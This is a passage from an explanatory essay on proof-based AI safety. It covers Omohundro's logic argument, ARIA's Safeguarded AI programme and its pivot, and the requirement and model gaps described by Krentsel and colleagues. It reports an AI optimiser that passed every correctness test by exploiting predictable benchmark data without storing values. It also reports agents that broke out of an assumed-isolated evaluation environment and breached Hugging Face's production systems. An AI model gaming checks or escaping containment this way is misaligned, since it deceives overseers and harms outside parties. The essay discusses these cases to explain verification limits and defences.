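Omohundro also argued from logic that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists, by Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. A structure is any collection of objects and relations that the axioms could describe. The theorem holds for first-order logic, whose statements begin with phrases such as "for every sequence s".

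Consider a DNA machine with one axiom and one safety claim:

Axiom: for every s, if the machine makes s, then s is on the approved list

Claim: for every s, if the machine makes s, then s is harmless

Suppose every sequence on the approved list is in fact harmless, so the machine is safe. The claim still doesn't follow from the axiom, because if the list contained a deadly virus and the machine made it, the axiom would still be true but the claim would be false.

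Adding a second axiom, "every sequence on the approved list is harmless", gives a two-step proof. But that axiom contains all the biological assumptions, and the completeness theorem doesn't help show whether it is true. If it is false, the proof is still valid, but the machine may be dangerous. So the argument works only if the axioms already describe the system and its surroundings well enough to exclude every world in which the system does harm.

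Even a perfect description of a program may not be enough to prove it safe. For example, a controller could list every proof from a fixed set of axioms and open a dangerous valve if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms that a program can list and that can express ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the valve stays shut. Stronger axioms could prove it, and no engineer would have a good reason to build such a controller, so this problem matters less in practice than gaps in the biology.

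The completeness theorem also sets no limit on the length of the proof. Omohundro acknowledged that proofs about complex systems can be large, and gave this as a reason to design systems with verification in mind. His practical advice does not depend on the theorem.

### ARIA's change of plan

The main public attempt to build such systems has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. When Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director, *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* in the German magazine t3n reported a budget of £59 million over four years. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI, then purely hypothetical, that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to check other AI systems in areas such as transport and energy.

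The programme had three technical areas. The first covered mathematical tools, the second was to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with guarantees, and the third was to apply the results. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team uses PRISM, the probability tool used in the TaxiNet analysis, to assess AI systems that manage business processes.

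The other Oxford team works on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, could let each device make its own decisions, but the University of Oxford says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting it. The team is developing specifications, test problems and a software platform. Grids are a favourable case because engineers already have both good equations for them and limits on voltage and load.

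ARIA then stopped selecting a team for the second area, according to an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists the area as cancelled because of a strategic pivot. The first area, which used to concentrate on controllers for physical systems, has expanded to include the verification of software and hardware. On the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA explains the pivot as a response to rapid progress in frontier AI and names cybersecurity as the field in which to demonstrate the tools. Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

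ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the new goal as an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. It cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If agents can write that much code, people need a way to check it without reading it all. The thesis still mentions wider uses, including balancing power grids and designing clinical trials.

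The cancelled area was the part closest to the 2024 proposal. ARIA says it cancelled the area because of progress in AI, not because an experiment failed, so the decision is weak evidence that the original idea can't work. But the programme set up to carry out that idea has stopped looking for a team to build the general workflow, and it hasn't produced a finished gatekeeper that could address Dickson's doubts.

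Verification already has a track record with the new targets. Examples in software include seL4 and SymCrypt. For protocols, Amazon's cloud division uses TLA+, a language for specifying how computers coordinate. Chip designers routinely prove small circuits correct. A proof published in 2023 for a unit that divides 64-bit floating-point numbers took 7.5 hours of computing. However, designers still test complete processors mainly by simulation. Omohundro hopes that proofs about chips could also support limits on how much computing power an AI system can use. Such a limit would restrict the system from outside, without requiring a definition of good behaviour.

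### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why these targets are easier. A proof shows that a program meets its written requirements under a written description of its environment, but people want to know whether the program will do what they intend in the real world. The requirement gap is the difference between the intention and the written requirements, and the model gap is the difference between the real world and its description.

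A third difference, the evaluation gap, occurs when a check accepts a program that violates the written requirements, for example because no test covered the case where it fails. A sound proof closes this gap if the trusted base is correct. It can't close the other two, because both depend on things outside the formula.

One of their examples is a store that keeps values for other programs. An AI optimiser made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test even though it had stopped storing the values. The benchmark generated its data in a predictable way, so the optimised program saved the starting number and recalculated the data on request. The requirement gap was the missing requirement that the store preserve whatever a client supplies. The model gap was that real data, unlike the benchmark's, aren't predictable. A proof about the benchmark's data would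 also have succeeded, because the program returned the right values for them.

The model gap also affects attempts to contain an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment that people assumed was isolated. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages, reached the internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that the agents could affect only the test environment would have relied on the false assumption that it was isolated. Krentsel and colleagues recommend checking that the isolation works before an evaluation starts.

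They argue that formal methods "shift the gaps but do not close them", and that nobody can certify that either gap is closed in an open and changing world. People can't list their judgements about every situation in advance, and often discover what they want only when they see the program do something else. A more detailed description of the environment can narrow the model gap, but as Barwise argued, a proof can't show that the description matches reality.

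Both gaps can close when the question is narrow enough. An 8-bit adder should return (x + y) mod 256, so for 200 and 100 it should return 44. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the rules of digital logic describe the circuit completely. If people want only correct sums, the written requirement is identical to the intention. Requirements for timing, power consumption and behaviour in extreme heat each need their own description and have their own gaps.

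For larger systems, Krentsel and colleagues name four conditions under which the gaps become more manageable:

| Condition | What it helps with | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authoritative document fixes what people want | Requirement gap | SymCrypt's code follows the ML-KEM standard | The standard |
| A stable interface limits the relevant surroundings | Model gap | A processor's instruction set | Heat, manufacturing faults, leaks through timing |
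| An existing program serves as a reference | Requirement gap | The machine code of seL4 must match its C code | The reference program |
| Data are good enough to learn a description of the surroundings | Model gap | A network that generates runway pictures for a verifier | Whether the learned description matches reality |

Cryptography, protocols and chips meet the first two conditions unusually well. A general-purpose AI assistant meets neither, since no document defines a good answer and no interface limits what users will do with it. TaxiNet falls in between, because it has a clear requirement for the aircraft but no definition of the images its camera might record.

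Where gaps remain, Krentsel and colleagues advise treating software from AI agents as possibly compromised. They recommend releasing it to a few users first, restricting its access, and monitoring the proof's assumptions as well as the results. When something goes wrong, they recommend correcting the requirements or the description of the environment, then verifying again. These measures complement a proof because operators can use its assumptions to decide what to monitor.

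The proof for the water tank assumes that customers lower the level by at most 2 metres an hour, or about 3.3 centimetres a minute. The burst main drains about 8.3 centimetres a minute. A monitor that measures the level every minute would reveal the false assumption while the level was still close to 5 metres, so the operators could close a valve. DNA screening gives no such early warning. If the world model classes a virus as harmless and it starts to spread, the outbreak is the first sign of the error, and the release can't be undone.
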